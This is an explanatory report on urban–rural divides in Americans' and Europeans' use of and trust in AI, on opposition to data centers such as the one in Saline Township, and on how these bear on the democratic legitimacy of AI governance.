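# Geographic Divides in Attitudes to AI and the Democratic Legitimacy of AI Governance

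## What do geographic divides, public consent and legitimacy mean here?

Attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI) vary with where people live. In the United States, city residents use and trust chatbots and other AI tools more than people in small towns and the countryside do. Researchers call this kind of difference the urban–rural gap and measure it in percentage points. The gap matters politically because governments are now deciding how fast companies may build powerful AI systems, under what rules and on whose land. Those decisions bind people who have little use for AI as well as people who rely on it every day. The democratic legitimacy of AI governance concerns whether such decisions are rightful and whether the public accepts them as rightful.

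Rural and urban Americans differ in how much they trust AI, but they mostly agree on two large questions of AI policy. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) finds that 48% of rural Americans do not trust AI at all, roughly double the urban share. Yet Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of Americans in March 2026 opposed building a data center (a building full of computers that trains or runs AI and other online services) where they live, with little difference between urban and rural respondents. An August poll that Embold Research ran for Heatmap Pro put opposition at 75%, and TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* also describes the opposition as cutting across the rural–urban split. On regulation, Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, reports that in all 50 states, including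 the most rural, more people worry about too little federal regulation of AI than about too much. Nationally the split is 41% to 27%, with more than a third unsure.

Much of the contradiction disappears once the terms are defined. "Rural" has several official and unofficial meanings, "attitudes to AI" covers at least five different things, and "AI policy" can refer to measures that place quite different demands on the public.

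### Ways of sorting places

The simplest way to classify people as urban, suburban or rural is to ask them. Pew Research Center (2018) asked, "How would you describe the community where you currently live?" Of the respondents, 25% chose urban, 43% suburban and 30% rural.

The Census Bureau uses density instead. Its *Urban and Rural* defines an urban area as a densely settled core with at least 2,000 housing units or 5,000 people, and everything else as rural. Before the 2020 census the minimum was 2,500 people, so the change reclassified some small towns as rural even though they had not lost residents.

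The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) classifies whole counties, starting from the federal list of metropolitan areas. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Rural Classifications*, a metropolitan area consists of central counties, which have an urban area of at least 50,000 people, plus outlying counties where at least a quarter of workers commute to the central counties or at least a quarter of jobs are held by people who commute from them. The department gives every county one of nine codes, which SRDC's *USDA ERS Releases Updated Rural-Urban Continuum Codes for U.S. Counties* (2024) lists. Codes 1 to 3 are for counties in metropolitan areas of a million people or more, 250,000 to a million, and fewer than 250,000. Codes 4 to 9 rank the remaining counties by urban population and by whether they border a metropolitan area. A county with code 9 has fewer than 5,000 urban residents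 and does not border a metropolitan area.

Region is the crudest of the four, since it groups Chicago with an Iowa farm, but it captures differences the others miss. In Gallup's data center poll, opposition ranged from 63% in the West to 76% in the Midwest.

Washtenaw County, Michigan, falls into different categories under different definitions. Its roughly 372,000 people live in and around Ann Arbor, a university city, and the county forms its own metropolitan area, so the USDA classifies all of it as metropolitan (code 2). The Census Bureau counts Ann Arbor and its built-up surroundings as urban and the open farmland as rural. If a pollster asked residents to describe where they live, some would say urban, some suburban and some rural, while a poll sorted by region would place them all in the Midwest. A developer is building a very large data center on farmland in the county's Saline Township,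 which Michigan Public (2025) describes as a rural community of under 3,000 people. The data center is rural under the Census definition but metropolitan under the USDA's.

Many places are rural by one definition and metropolitan by another. About 66 million Americans live in Census-defined rural areas but only 46 million in nonmetropolitan counties, and 56% of the Census-rural population lives in metropolitan counties. Any headline figure should therefore come with its definition. *Rural Americans are Concerned About the Impact of Data Centers* (White, Low and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding, based on the Census categories, that 87% of existing data centers are in urban areas while 67% of planned ones are going to rural communities. Some of those rural sites are presumably, like Saline's, in counties that economists would count as metropolitan.

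None of the methods is entirely right. Pew Research Center's *Evaluating what makes a U.S. community urban, suburban or rural* compared people's own descriptions of their communities with the USDA codes, collapsed into three groups. In counties coded rural, 68% of people called their community rural, but in the big metropolitan counties coded urban, only 32% called theirs urban. County codes therefore identify rural people fairly well but are poor at separating city dwellers from suburbanites, so an "urban" average from county data is largely a suburban one.

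How people describe the place they live also varies with their party. Pew Research Center's *Urban, suburban or rural?*, which sampled 13,200 adults, found that in similar places Republicans were more likely to say "rural" and Democrats "urban". The effect is small next to that of actual density, but it can distort the urban–rural gap on any question that divides the parties, and the parties have recently swapped positions on AI. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures were 44% and 56%, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*. If self-description made the trust gap between city and country look slightly too wide in 2024, it probably makes the gap look slightly too narrow now.

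### Five attitudes that polls run together

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, starts from the point that what people think, feel and do about something are separate, and one does not translate directly into another. When comparing AI opinion across places, it helps to distinguish using AI, trusting AI, trusting the companies that make it, expecting good effects from it, and wanting rules for it.

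Use is a behavior, but even that is hard to measure. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of American adults in February 2026 said they ever use AI chatbots. The Rutgers survey, in July, found that 72% had used at least one major AI tool. The two surveys differ in wording and date, and Pew draws its panel at random while Rutgers used an online sample filled by quotas. Neither number is wrong, but comparing a rural figure from one survey with an urban figure from the other would mostly measure differences between the surveys.

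People's use of AI often does not match their trust in it. In the Rutgers series, confidence in AI stayed at 46% while use rose from 50% to 72%, and 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI. Americans under 30 are the clearest case. Two thirds use chatbots and 48% expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years, both the highest shares of any age group. So low use in a rural county does not by itself show distrust. Six in ten people who never use chatbots give lack of interest as a major reason.

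Trust in AI companies is a judgment about people and firms, so someone can find a chatbot reliable and its maker untrustworthy, or the other way round. About six in ten adults told Pew they were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

Expectations of AI depend heavily on what the pollster asks about. Over 20 years, 16% of Americans expect a positive effect on society and 40% a negative one, while 23% expect a positive effect on themselves personally and 31% a negative one. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* reports expectations for 13 areas of life. People were most optimistic about medical research, where 57% expect good and 16% harm, and least optimistic about privacy and data security, where 6% expect good and 69% harm. Regular users of AI were less pessimistic than others about AI in general but no more favorable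 toward data centers.

Wanting rules for AI is a view about government, and people who disagree on almost everything else can share it. After the parties switched positions on confidence in AI, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans still wanted strict regulation. Urban and rural people can therefore differ widely in their trust in AI yet agree on rules. A rural skeptic may want rules because AI seems dangerous, while an urban user may want them because AI now affects their job and their data.

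People can also agree for different reasons. White and colleagues found that 58% of rural respondents were very worried about how data centers affect electricity costs, compared with 47% of urban respondents, while worry about water was similar everywhere. Their sample of roughly 1,000 people had a higher share of college graduates than the country does, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

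### Three things frontier AI policy can ask of people

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Frontier AI policy covers public decisions about building, regulating or slowing them. These decisions involve at least three requests to the public, which affect people in very different ways.

Communities are being asked to accept a fast buildout of data centers. The Trump administration wants them built quickly so that the United States stays ahead of China, and a July 2025 executive order streamlined permits for projects above 100 megawatts or $500 million, according to *A Michigan farm town voted down plans* (Goldman, 2026, *Fortune*). President Trump has criticized communities that block such projects. The benefit is mostly national, or at least advertised as national, while the construction traffic and the loss of farmland are local.

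Another is to accept safety rules on developers, for example a duty to test a model before release or to report serious accidents. These rules impose almost no burden on an ordinary household, except perhaps a longer wait for a product. In the Rutgers survey, 59% preferred strict regulation and 25% minimal regulation to promote innovation. Safety rules don't require any particular town to host anything, which may be part of why opinion on them varies so little by place.

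The third is to accept a slowdown, meaning a deliberate delay in training or releasing stronger models. Benefits would then arrive later or not at all, and places that hope to gain from AI would lose more. Polls have barely tested whether people would accept these losses. Pew found that 63% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, but the question didn't mention any losses. Thinking that AI is moving too fast is very different from being willing to give up a plant, a tax base or a medical treatment to slow it.

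A moratorium, a temporary legal ban, fits two of these requests. If one county bans new data centers, the developer may go to the next county, and frontier AI continues as before. A national ban would slow frontier AI. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports that 49% of respondents support a moratorium on building data centers, 16% oppose one and 27% are neutral, but it is hard to know whether they had a local or a national ban in mind. Only 8% of those who opposed data centers knew of one near their home, so many of them can hardly be objecting because they live beside one. In Gallup's follow-up questions, opponents mostly named water, energy and pollution, and a smaller group named AI.

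### Legitimacy and consent

Legitimacy is the rightfulness of a rule or an authority. Philosophers mostly use the word in a normative sense, to mean that an authority deserves to be obeyed, whatever people believe about it. Social scientists more often use it descriptively, to mean that people believe the authority is rightful. For example, a driver may pay a parking ticket believing that the city has the right to fine her, even though the council never lawfully passed the ordinance. The fine then has descriptive legitimacy but not normative legitimacy. The reverse is true when a fine is lawful but everyone thinks the city has no right to impose it.

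The usual terms for the sources of legitimacy come from two political scientists who studied the European Union. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from having a say, from output legitimacy, which comes from good results. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which comes from a fair and open process in between. Suppose a school district must close one of its two elementary schools. The decision has input legitimacy if parents elected the board that makes it. It has throughput legitimacy if the board publishes its figures, holds open hearings and judges both schools by the same standard. It has output legitimacy if the remaining school teaches the children well and the district balances its budget.

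Consent is people's acceptance of a decision that binds them, even one they would not have made. Parents at the closed school consent when they enroll their children in the other one and keep paying their taxes, even if they vote against the whole board next time. Political scientists call this acceptance by the losing side losers' consent, and democracies depend on it. Consent requires less than approval but more than giving in, because a person who stops objecting only because they ran out of money has not accepted the decision.

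Saline Township shows how hard these ideas can be to apply. In September 2025 its planning commission rejected the data center, which is meant for OpenAI and Oracle, and the elected board voted it down 4–1. The developer and the landowners sued two days later, arguing that the township had unlawfully shut out a legitimate use of land. The township settled within weeks and secured about $14 million in community benefits, more than ten times its annual budget. Construction followed in November. Critics object on throughput grounds, saying the settlement bypassed a referendum that an ordinary rezoning could have triggered. A judge rejected one neighbor's challenge because it came too late and a video showed the board voting in an open meeting. The township's lawyer in the case responds to critics that zoning power "is not absolute" and that a town must have a reason to say no.

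Legitimacy here also depends on which public should decide. Input legitimacy looks poor if judged by the township's votes, but Michigan's voters elected the governor who courted the project, and state law sets the limits on local zoning. People who think the state should decide will see a small community unable to veto a lawful project, while those who think the township should decide will see an overruled election. Consent is equally unclear, since the only board member who voted in favor said she did so because she did not believe the township could win in court.

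A low poll rating for AI does not show whether its governance is legitimate. Most polls on AI measure opinions of the technology, while legitimacy concerns those who make the rules about it. People often dislike a tax without doubting the legislature's right to levy it. No poll can establish normative legitimacy, because a popular policy can still wrong the minority that bears its burdens.

Confidence in government comes closer to measuring legitimacy. Two thirds of American adults have little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. In Stanford HAI's comparison of countries, the United States had the lowest trust in its own government to regulate AI, at 31% against a global average of 54%. But whether a government can regulate "effectively" is a question about competence, which bears on output legitimacy rather than on the right to decide. Confidence also depends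 on which party is in power. Between 2024 and 2026, as the White House passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose by 20 points to 74%. People seem to be judging whoever holds office more than rejecting the government's right to govern.

People defying permits and court orders, or refusing to recognize the result of a vote, would be better evidence of lost legitimacy. In Saline Township, opponents picketed and went to court, and one resident started a recall effort against three board members. However angry they are with the board, they are still working through the township's institutions.

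## How far apart are urban and rural Americans on AI, and why?

In the national surveys that compare the two groups, rural Americans are 11 to about 24 percentage points less likely than city residents to trust AI, depending on the question, but both have similar expectations about its effect on the country.

The most commonly quoted figures come from three sources. Search Engine Journal's *Who Trusts AI* gives late-2024 results by place from the National AI Opinion Monitor, a repeated survey run by Rutgers University researchers. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents the polling company Morning Consult's figures for spring 2026. *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers use rather than trust, with estimates made for Microsoft of the rate of AI use in every US county.

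| Source | Date and sample | Measure | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search Engine Journal | Oct–Nov 2024, 4,767 adults | Trust AI to act in the public interest | 53% | 38% |
| Search Engine Journal | Same survey | Trust companies to use AI responsibly | 53% | 42% |
| Laughlin | March–April 2026, 700–5,000 interviews per brand each month | Net trust (share who trust minus share who distrust) in AI brands | +17.9 | +6.8 |
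| Laughlin | May 6, 2026, 1,048 adults | Do not trust AI at all | about 24% | 48% |
| Misra and colleagues | May 2026, estimates for 3,143 counties | Working-age people who use AI | 32.9% | 16.2% |

### What the trust questions measure

Megan Schumann, writing for Rutgers, explains that the monitor counts people as trusting AI if they have "a fair amount" or "a great deal" of confidence in it to act in the public interest. The 15-point gap on that question was measured two years ago. Rutgers' announcement of the July–August 2026 wave breaks confidence down by party but not by place, so it doesn't show whether the gap has grown or shrunk.

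Morning Consult's 48% is the most striking number in the table but also one of the least precise. Its sample of 1,048 adults contains perhaps 250 rural people, so sampling error alone could move the rural figure by about six points either way. The 24-point gap is still far too wide to be chance. It opened up while trust was falling across the country, as the national share who do not trust AI at all rose from 27% to 36% in nine months.

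The brand scores measure only whether people trust particular names such as Gemini or OpenAI "to do the right thing". Suburban residents scored +10.1, much closer to rural residents than to city residents, so the divide on this measure is between cities and everywhere else.

Part of the brand gap may reflect unfamiliarity rather than suspicion. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30% of city residents trust a brand and 20% distrust it, for a net score of +10. If rural residents split in the same proportion but are half as likely to know the brand, 15% trust it and 10% distrust it, and the net score falls to +5 with no extra hostility. This is plausible because on average 58% of Americans have no opinion of a leading AI brand, and the share is about 20 points higher among people who don't use AI. But unfamiliarity can't explain the 48% who answered "do not trust at all", because that is a definite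 answer.

### How Microsoft arrives at a number for every county

Microsoft's figures come from software logs rather than a survey. The researchers start with anonymized records of people using Microsoft products, mostly on desktop and laptop computers. Among people with at least 90 minutes of use in a month, they calculate the share who opened a major AI service, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Microsoft's own Copilot. They estimate each person's county from their internet address.

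Many counties have too few such users for the raw share to mean much. To fill the holes, the researchers fit a statistical model with this core equation:

logit(μ) = α + xβ + s + u + ε

Here μ is a county's true rate of AI use, and the logit function converts a share between 0 and 1 to an unlimited scale so that separate influences can be added together. The national baseline is α. The term xβ captures the county's age mix and its type (metropolitan, micropolitan or rural), s is the effect shared by counties in the same state, u is the effect shared with neighboring counties, and ε is the remainder. The estimate depends mainly on a county's own data when it has many users, and on the other terms when it has very few. For example, the estimate for Harding County, New Mexico, which has 635 residents, comes almost entirely from its neighbors, age mix and type.

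The researchers then replace 268 unreliable estimates with simpler ones that use only age and state. They adjust every county for computer and smartphone ownership and broadband use, and rescale the results so they average out to the national rate of about 31%.

So the rural figure is partly an inference. Microsoft uses county type both as an input to the model and to report the results. The researchers estimate how much being rural lowers AI use from the rural counties with decent data, then apply that estimate to the ones without. This doesn't invent a gap, since the effect has to appear in the counties with decent data first. But if the sparsest counties are unusual, nobody would notice. The broadband adjustment also automatically lowers estimates for badly connected places.

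Misra and colleagues checked the model by leaving out one state at a time and predicting its counties from the rest. The predictions correlated at 0.88 with the full estimates, with an average error of 2 points. This is reassuring about the 1,602 counties in the test, each with more than 10,000 regular Microsoft users, but less so about places like Harding County, where there are no independent county data to check the estimates against.

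"Rural" is also a narrow category here. The researchers use the USDA's nine county codes and apply the label only to codes 8 and 9, counties with fewer than 5,000 urban residents. They classify nonmetropolitan counties with larger towns as "micropolitan", where use is 21.8%. The 16.2% figure therefore covers only the least urban counties, not everyone outside metropolitan areas.

A survey that used an entirely different method found the same broad pattern. Shorenstein Center's *AI across America* (2025) summarizes a poll of nearly 21,000 adults by the Civic Health and Institutions Project (CHIP50), enough to give results for every state. Half of adults had used a major AI tool. The share was at least 40% in every state except West Virginia, where it was 33%, and rural people were substantially less likely to have used one. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *America's new AI map shows something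 surprising* that West Virginia is also last in Microsoft's ranking, at 20.8%.

The ratio of metropolitan to rural AI use within a single state can be about the same as in the country as a whole. In Minnesota, Microsoft's figures are 28.4% in metropolitan counties and 13.1% in rural ones (Axios, 2026). AI use also varies widely among cities. Axios' *AI adoption splits along urban-rural lines* (2026) puts it at almost 40% in the Washington, D.C., area and just over 25% in Pittsburgh's, a gap nearly as wide as the one between metropolitan and rural America.

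### Where the gap mostly disappears

The American Communities Project, a research group, sorts US counties into 15 types, from Big Cities to Aging Farmlands, using 36 pieces of data about each county. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 5,489 adults for the group in August and September 2025, and *America in 2025* (Chinni and Pinkus, 2025) reports the results.

Only 31% of people expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, and most county types were near that average. The highest and lowest shares were both in rural county types, at 35% in LDS Enclaves (counties in the interior West with many Latter-day Saints) and 26% in Rural Middle America. Nationally, 62% agreed that AI needs more regulation. In Aging Farmlands, where people generally want less government, 55% agreed, only slightly fewer than the 59% in college towns.

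If the interviews were spread evenly, each type had about 370 respondents, which gives a margin of error of around 5 points. The survey would have detected a 15-point divide between city and country on these questions, but it could easily have missed a 4-point one. There are hints of a gap that size, with 41% in Big Cities and Urban Suburbs positive about AI's effect on daily life outside work, compared with 37% nationally.

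The same survey did find a big gap in use. Among people who had heard of tools like ChatGPT, more than half in Big Cities and Urban Suburbs used one at least every two weeks, compared with 22% in Aging Farmlands and 19% in Native American Lands. The last two figures may not be fully comparable with the others, because Ipsos reached people in those two community types by phone and offered a yes-or-no answer, while everyone else filled in an online questionnaire. People who join online panels are also probably more comfortable with technology.

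State surveys also suggest that policy views don't sort neatly by place. Northeastern University, one of the institutions behind CHIP50, notes that worry about too little regulation was strongest in Missouri and Washington, while worry about government overreach was strongest in New York and Tennessee. Each pair includes one Democratic and one Republican state. Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) covers surveys of 19,564 adults in 11 states and 28 congressional districts. Support for a treaty against weapons that fire without a human command ranged from 69% to 84% across these places.

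### Party now pulls against place

Rural areas lean Republican, which was consistent with the urban-rural trust gap in late 2024. In the Rutgers monitor, Republicans had less confidence in AI than Democrats then, but they now have more.

Other polls show the same movement. Gottfried and colleagues found in February 2026 that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly. Two years earlier, the parties had barely differed. In Morning Consult's tracking, Democrats' net trust in AI brands fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near 18. The change of president is the most likely cause, though none of these polls tests that directly.

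If party drove the urban–rural gap, rural trust in AI should have risen relative to urban trust between 2024 and 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that Republicans make up 60% of partisans in the countryside and 40% in the city, and that people of the same party think alike wherever they live. In the monitor's 2024 figures, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident in AI, so trust would be 51.6% in the city and 49.4% in the countryside. In the 2026 figures, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were confident, so trust would be 48.8% in the city and 51.2% in the countryside, reversing the 2-point gap.

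In Morning Consult's 2026 data, Republicans are among the groups that trust AI most, and rural residents are among those that trust it least. Both can be true only if rural people trust AI less than city people of the same political leaning, and by a fair margin. Comparing people within the same party would have made the urban–rural gap look a little smaller in 2024, but would make it look larger today.

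Party is also a poor predictor of AI use. In Microsoft's estimates, Utah and Texas rank third and fourth among the states and DC, at 35.9% and 35.4%, ahead of California. West Virginia, which is just as reliably Republican, is at the bottom.

### Who lives there, or the place itself?

A gap between urban and rural attitudes can arise in two ways. Rural residents are on average older, less educated and poorer than urban residents, which may explain part of the gap. This is the composition effect. Any gap that remains between similar people in different places is the place effect.

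Suppose 60% of college graduates and 40% of everyone else trust AI, wherever they live, and graduates make up 40% of city residents and 20% of rural residents. City trust is then 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 40 = 48%, and rural trust is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40 = 44%. Education alone produces a 4-point gap, even though where people live has no effect on their trust. If a survey finds a 15-point gap, the other 11 points must come from something else, such as other differences between the two populations or a place effect.

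A shortcut is to multiply the difference in the share of graduates (20 points) by the difference in trust between graduates and others (20 points). The same method works with Morning Consult's data, in which college graduates give AI brands a net score of +17.9 and everyone else +8.3. If we keep the invented 20-point difference in graduates, education accounts for about 2 of the 11 points between urban and rural residents. Income would add something, as people earning over $100,000 score +23.7 and those earning under $50,000 score +7.8. But the two contributions can't simply be added, because graduates and high earners are largely the same people.

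Chatbot use falls sharply with age. Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans 50 and older don't use chatbots* (2026) shows that 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those 65 and over. If one county had ten more older people and ten fewer young people per hundred adults than another, its rate of use would be 4.3 points lower for that reason alone. A brief on AI as a source of health information (Illinois Institute for Rural Affairs, 2026) describes the typical active user as young, non-White and college-educated, which is close to the reverse of the typical rural resident.

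AI use can be especially high in college towns. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* (2026) puts average use at 28.6% in counties with a high share of 18-to-24-year-olds and 20.3% in the others. The estimate for Story County, Iowa, home of Iowa State University, is 64.2%, far above that of any large metropolitan area.

Rural people also differ from one another in AI use by age and education. Nebraska Rural Poll's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports a mail survey of 1,010 people, nearly all of them outside the state's metropolitan areas. Overall, 27% had used an AI tool, including 55% of those aged 19 to 29 and 9% of those 65 and older. Among people with a four-year degree, 40% had used one, compared with 4% of those with a high school diploma or less. The response rate was only 17%, but differences this large would remain even with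 considerable survey error.

### Studies that compare similar people

*Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists* (Ford and Ford, 2026), published by the Phoenix Center, a think tank, is the most careful test of the gap in AI use. It uses responses from 7,209 adults in a 2025 wave of the Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey. In metropolitan areas, 59.5% said someone in their household had used AI in the past two months, compared with 54.5% elsewhere. When Ford and Ford compared people of the same age, income, education, sex and race who were equally likely to work from home, the 5-point gap shrank to 1.5 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

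Differences in who lives where appear to explain nearly all of the gap in use, but that conclusion is tentative for three reasons. First, the margin around the adjusted gap of 1.5 runs from roughly −2.5 to +5.5, so the data can't rule out that the entire raw gap remains after adjustment. Second, "not metropolitan" covers 48% of the sample, though only about one American in seven lives in a nonmetropolitan county. The category must therefore include many people from smaller cities and suburbs, which would blur any effect of living somewhere truly remote. Third, holding telework constant may remove too much, because jobs that people can do from home cluster in and around cities, and that is arguably part of the effect of place.

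Ford and Ford did find one difference that held up. Among people who already used AI, metropolitan residents used it for about 10% more purposes than similar people elsewhere.

Microsoft's chief data scientist, Juan Lavista Ferres, interprets his own data the other way. He told Lichtenberg that "even controlling for all those factors", such as age and income, "you still have a big gap", but he gave no figure for the remaining gap. His controls also describe counties rather than individuals, which makes the test weaker, and the model that produced the estimates already includes county type. The paper warns against treating the patterns as causal.

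The two findings may be compatible. If the place effect is concentrated in the most remote counties, it would show up under Microsoft's narrow definition of rural but be diluted under Ford and Ford's broad one. This seems the most likely explanation, but confirming it would take a large survey of individuals with proper county codes.

The evidence on trust is much thinner. The Rutgers and Morning Consult gaps are raw differences, without controls. *Adopting AI* (2023) used a regression to predict an index of support for AI from urban residence, age, gender, race, education, party and prior knowledge of AI, among other things. The coefficient on urban residence was 0.015, half its standard error, compared with −0.365 for gender, so place had essentially no effect. But the study dates from a time when most people had no settled view of AI. It found no effect of party either, and by 2026 the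 parties were 12 points apart.

Composition probably explains most of the gap in use between metropolitan areas and the rest of the country, some of the gap in use for the remotest counties, and less than half of the gap in trust. The estimate for trust is the least certain, since it depends on education contributing only a couple of points and on party now working in the opposite direction.

Even a perfect set of controls would not separate the effect of living in a place from people's choice to live there. Someone who likes new technology is more likely to leave a small town for a city than a neighbor of the same age and schooling who doesn't like it. In a survey, the resulting difference would look like an effect of place, even though living there hadn't changed anyone's attitudes.

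### Weak internet access

Poor internet access is the most obvious explanation for low rural AI use, but it is hard to test. Microsoft's estimates can't test it because they are partly based on broadband data. Ford and Ford conclude that the AI divide comes from differences in education and skills, not access, but they rely on the Household Pulse Survey, which is conducted online and so is least likely to include the people with the worst access.

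Most people in Pew's survey who don't use chatbots cited lack of interest, and fewer than a third said not knowing how to use one was a major reason. This suggests that access isn't the main obstacle, but Pew offered only five possible reasons, and a poor internet connection wasn't one of them.

The Rutgers monitor interviews people online, so its 15-point gap in trust is between city and rural residents who all have some internet connection. Slow internet could still lower trust indirectly, by keeping people from trying AI and getting used to it. In Nebraska, 32% of those who felt well informed about AI were at least moderately confident that it serves the public, compared with just over 10% of those who felt uninformed. But people who like AI also read more about it, so the Nebraska figures can't show whether feeling informed raises confidence or the reverse.

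### Less use for it at work

A simpler possibility is that current AI products are less useful for the work rural people do. Misra and colleagues found that AI use was higher in counties with more jobs in professional services, information, finance and health care, and lower in counties with more jobs in manufacturing, farming, construction and mining. The pattern held among counties of the same type with similar ages and incomes. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, conceded something similar when he told Axios that "we have to make the products useful and easy for people to use".

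It would also fit the lack of interest that non-users report. Rural people don't seem to think AI is useless in principle. In the Nebraska poll, 56% of people working in agriculture expected AI to have a positive effect on farming over the next ten years, and 27% expected it to improve their own well-being, the highest share of any occupation. But these are forecasts, and most of these Nebraskans had never used an AI tool.

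This explanation accounts for use much better than for trust, because a rancher who has no use for a chatbot has no particular reason to distrust it.

### Distrust of institutions

Perhaps rural people distrust AI because they distrust whoever is behind it. The Nebraska poll looks like good evidence for this. In it, 51% of respondents were not at all confident that AI is used in the best interest of the public, and another 31% were only slightly confident. Yet 44% expected AI to improve health care, so they seem to doubt the people in charge of AI more than AI itself.

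However, Americans in general think this way. When Morning Consult asked a national sample who can be trusted to use AI responsibly, only the respondents themselves, their families and their friends scored above zero. AI companies scored −14 and the federal government −28, while expectations for health care were positive. A view that nearly everyone holds can explain the difference between rural and urban people only if rural people hold it more strongly. They may do so, since the Rutgers monitor found an 11-point gap between the two groups in trust in companies that use AI.

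If rural doubts about AI came from general distrust of the country's leadership, they should have eased as rural areas warmed to the new administration. The American Communities Project found that, between 2024 and 2025, the share of people hopeful about the country's next few years rose 16 points in Rural Middle America and 19 points in Aging Farmlands. Yet Rural Middle America was the community type least likely to expect good things from AI for the country, and in 2026 rural adults were still twice as likely as urban adults not to trust AI at all. This rough test suggests that distrust of the country's leadership does not fully explain rural wariness of AI.

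### Place resentment

Place resentment is the belief that one's kind of place gets less than its share of resources, respect and power. The political scientist Katherine Cramer described it in *The Politics of Resentment* (2016), after years of joining regulars' conversations in diners, gas stations and similar places around Wisconsin. Many of the rural people she listened to thought the cities took their tax money, made the decisions and looked down on them. Another political scientist, Kal Munis, later developed survey questions to measure place resentment nationally and found it stronger among rural people than among urban people.

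Neither of them was studying AI, but the idea could apply to it. A handful of companies in a few rich cities build the technology, and people in small towns hear that it will change their lives. Results from Nebraska fit this idea. In the Panhandle, the part of the state farthest from Omaha and the capital, Lincoln, only 8% were at least moderately confident that AI serves the public, compared with 24% in the rural southeast, close to both cities. The poll doesn't adjust those figures for age or education, so the gap may reflect differences in who lives in each region.

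Other evidence points away from resentment as the main cause. In the Rutgers monitor, the urban-rural gap in trust was smaller for companies using AI than for AI itself, and rural residents trusted the companies slightly more (42%) than the technology (38%). If resentment were the main cause, rural residents should be most suspicious when a question names the companies.

Rural non-use of AI looks much more like indifference than protest. If resentment were behind it, rural non-users should be more likely to have refused AI deliberately. About a third of non-users in the Household Pulse Survey said they had actively opted out. Ford and Ford found that non-users outside metropolitan areas were no more likely to have done so than similar non-users inside them, while women and people who work from home were more likely to. Resentment may still affect how rural people judge AI companies and the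 officials who court them, but that remains a reasonable guess because these surveys report trust in AI without measuring resentment in the same people.

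## Do the same gaps appear in other countries?

The same gap appears in the European Union and the United Kingdom, where city residents view AI more favorably than rural residents do, by 10 points on one EU question and 16 on a British one. In the EU, opinion differs much more by age, education or nationality than by place. For most other countries, the best-known comparisons use national averages, which don't show differences between cities and rural areas.

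### The European Union

The European Commission polls people in every member state through its Eurobarometer surveys, mostly in person. Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) found that 60% of respondents in large towns thought the most recent digital technologies, including AI, had a positive impact on society, compared with 50% in rural villages. The interviews took place in April and May 2024. The question covers more than AI, because interviewers defined these technologies to include smartphones, laptops and robots.

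On a question about skills, the gap between large towns and rural villages was much smaller than the gaps by age, education or country. In large towns, 74% of people thought they could use these technologies well enough in daily life, compared with 65% in rural villages, a gap of 9 points. The gap was 30 points between people aged 15 to 24 and those 55 and over, and 39 points between people who studied until at least 20 and those who left school by 15. Sweden and Romania, the most and least confident countries, were 35 points apart, though a comparison of the two extremes among 27 countries will always show a large gap.

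Differences in education and age could account for a good part of the 9-point gap between villages and large towns. If villages had ten more early school leavers per hundred people than large towns, and ten fewer people who studied past age 20, that alone would produce about 4 of the 9 points. An older village population would add something, though the two effects overlap because older Europeans tend to have left school earlier. Eurobarometer reports raw differences, so its figures can't show how large the gap would be between people of similar age and education.

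Eurobarometer reports differences in attitudes to robots and AI at work by age, schooling, income, occupation and size of employer, but not by type of place. This hints that any gap between types of place is small, but doesn't prove it. Half of people working in agriculture, forestry and fishing took a positive view, compared with 66% to 71% in other sectors, which fits the American evidence that current AI products suit rural work less well.

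The divides in use are even wider. According to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), a third of EU residents aged 16 to 74 used generative AI (tools that produce text, images or other content on request) during a three-month period in 2025. The share was 64% among the youngest group and 7% among the oldest, and it ranged from 48% in Denmark to 18% in Romania. As in the United States, most non-users (64%) gave a lack of need as their main reason, and only 14% said they didn't know how to use it.

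Economics Observatory, a British site where economists explain research, notes that Microsoft's estimate for Denmark, by contrast, is under 30%. The estimates probably differ because one uses survey answers and the other uses Microsoft's software records.

### The United Kingdom

*UK Compass* reports a December 2025 survey of 2,774 adults by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, with YouGov collecting the data. In large urban areas, 30% of people were excited about AI, compared with 14% in rural areas. That gap is wider than the one between university graduates (25%) and people who left education at around 16 (15%), so in Britain, unlike in the EU, place seems to matter at least as much as schooling.

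Some of this gap also comes from differences in who lives in each place. In the survey, 30% of ethnic minority respondents were excited, against 17% of White British respondents, and Britain's ethnic minorities live mostly in cities. If, for illustration, they made up 40% of a large city and 5% of the countryside, that difference alone would account for between 4 and 5 of the 16 points. London also raises the urban average. It stands out on nearly every measure in the survey, and 71% of its respondents had used AI tools, against 60% nationally.

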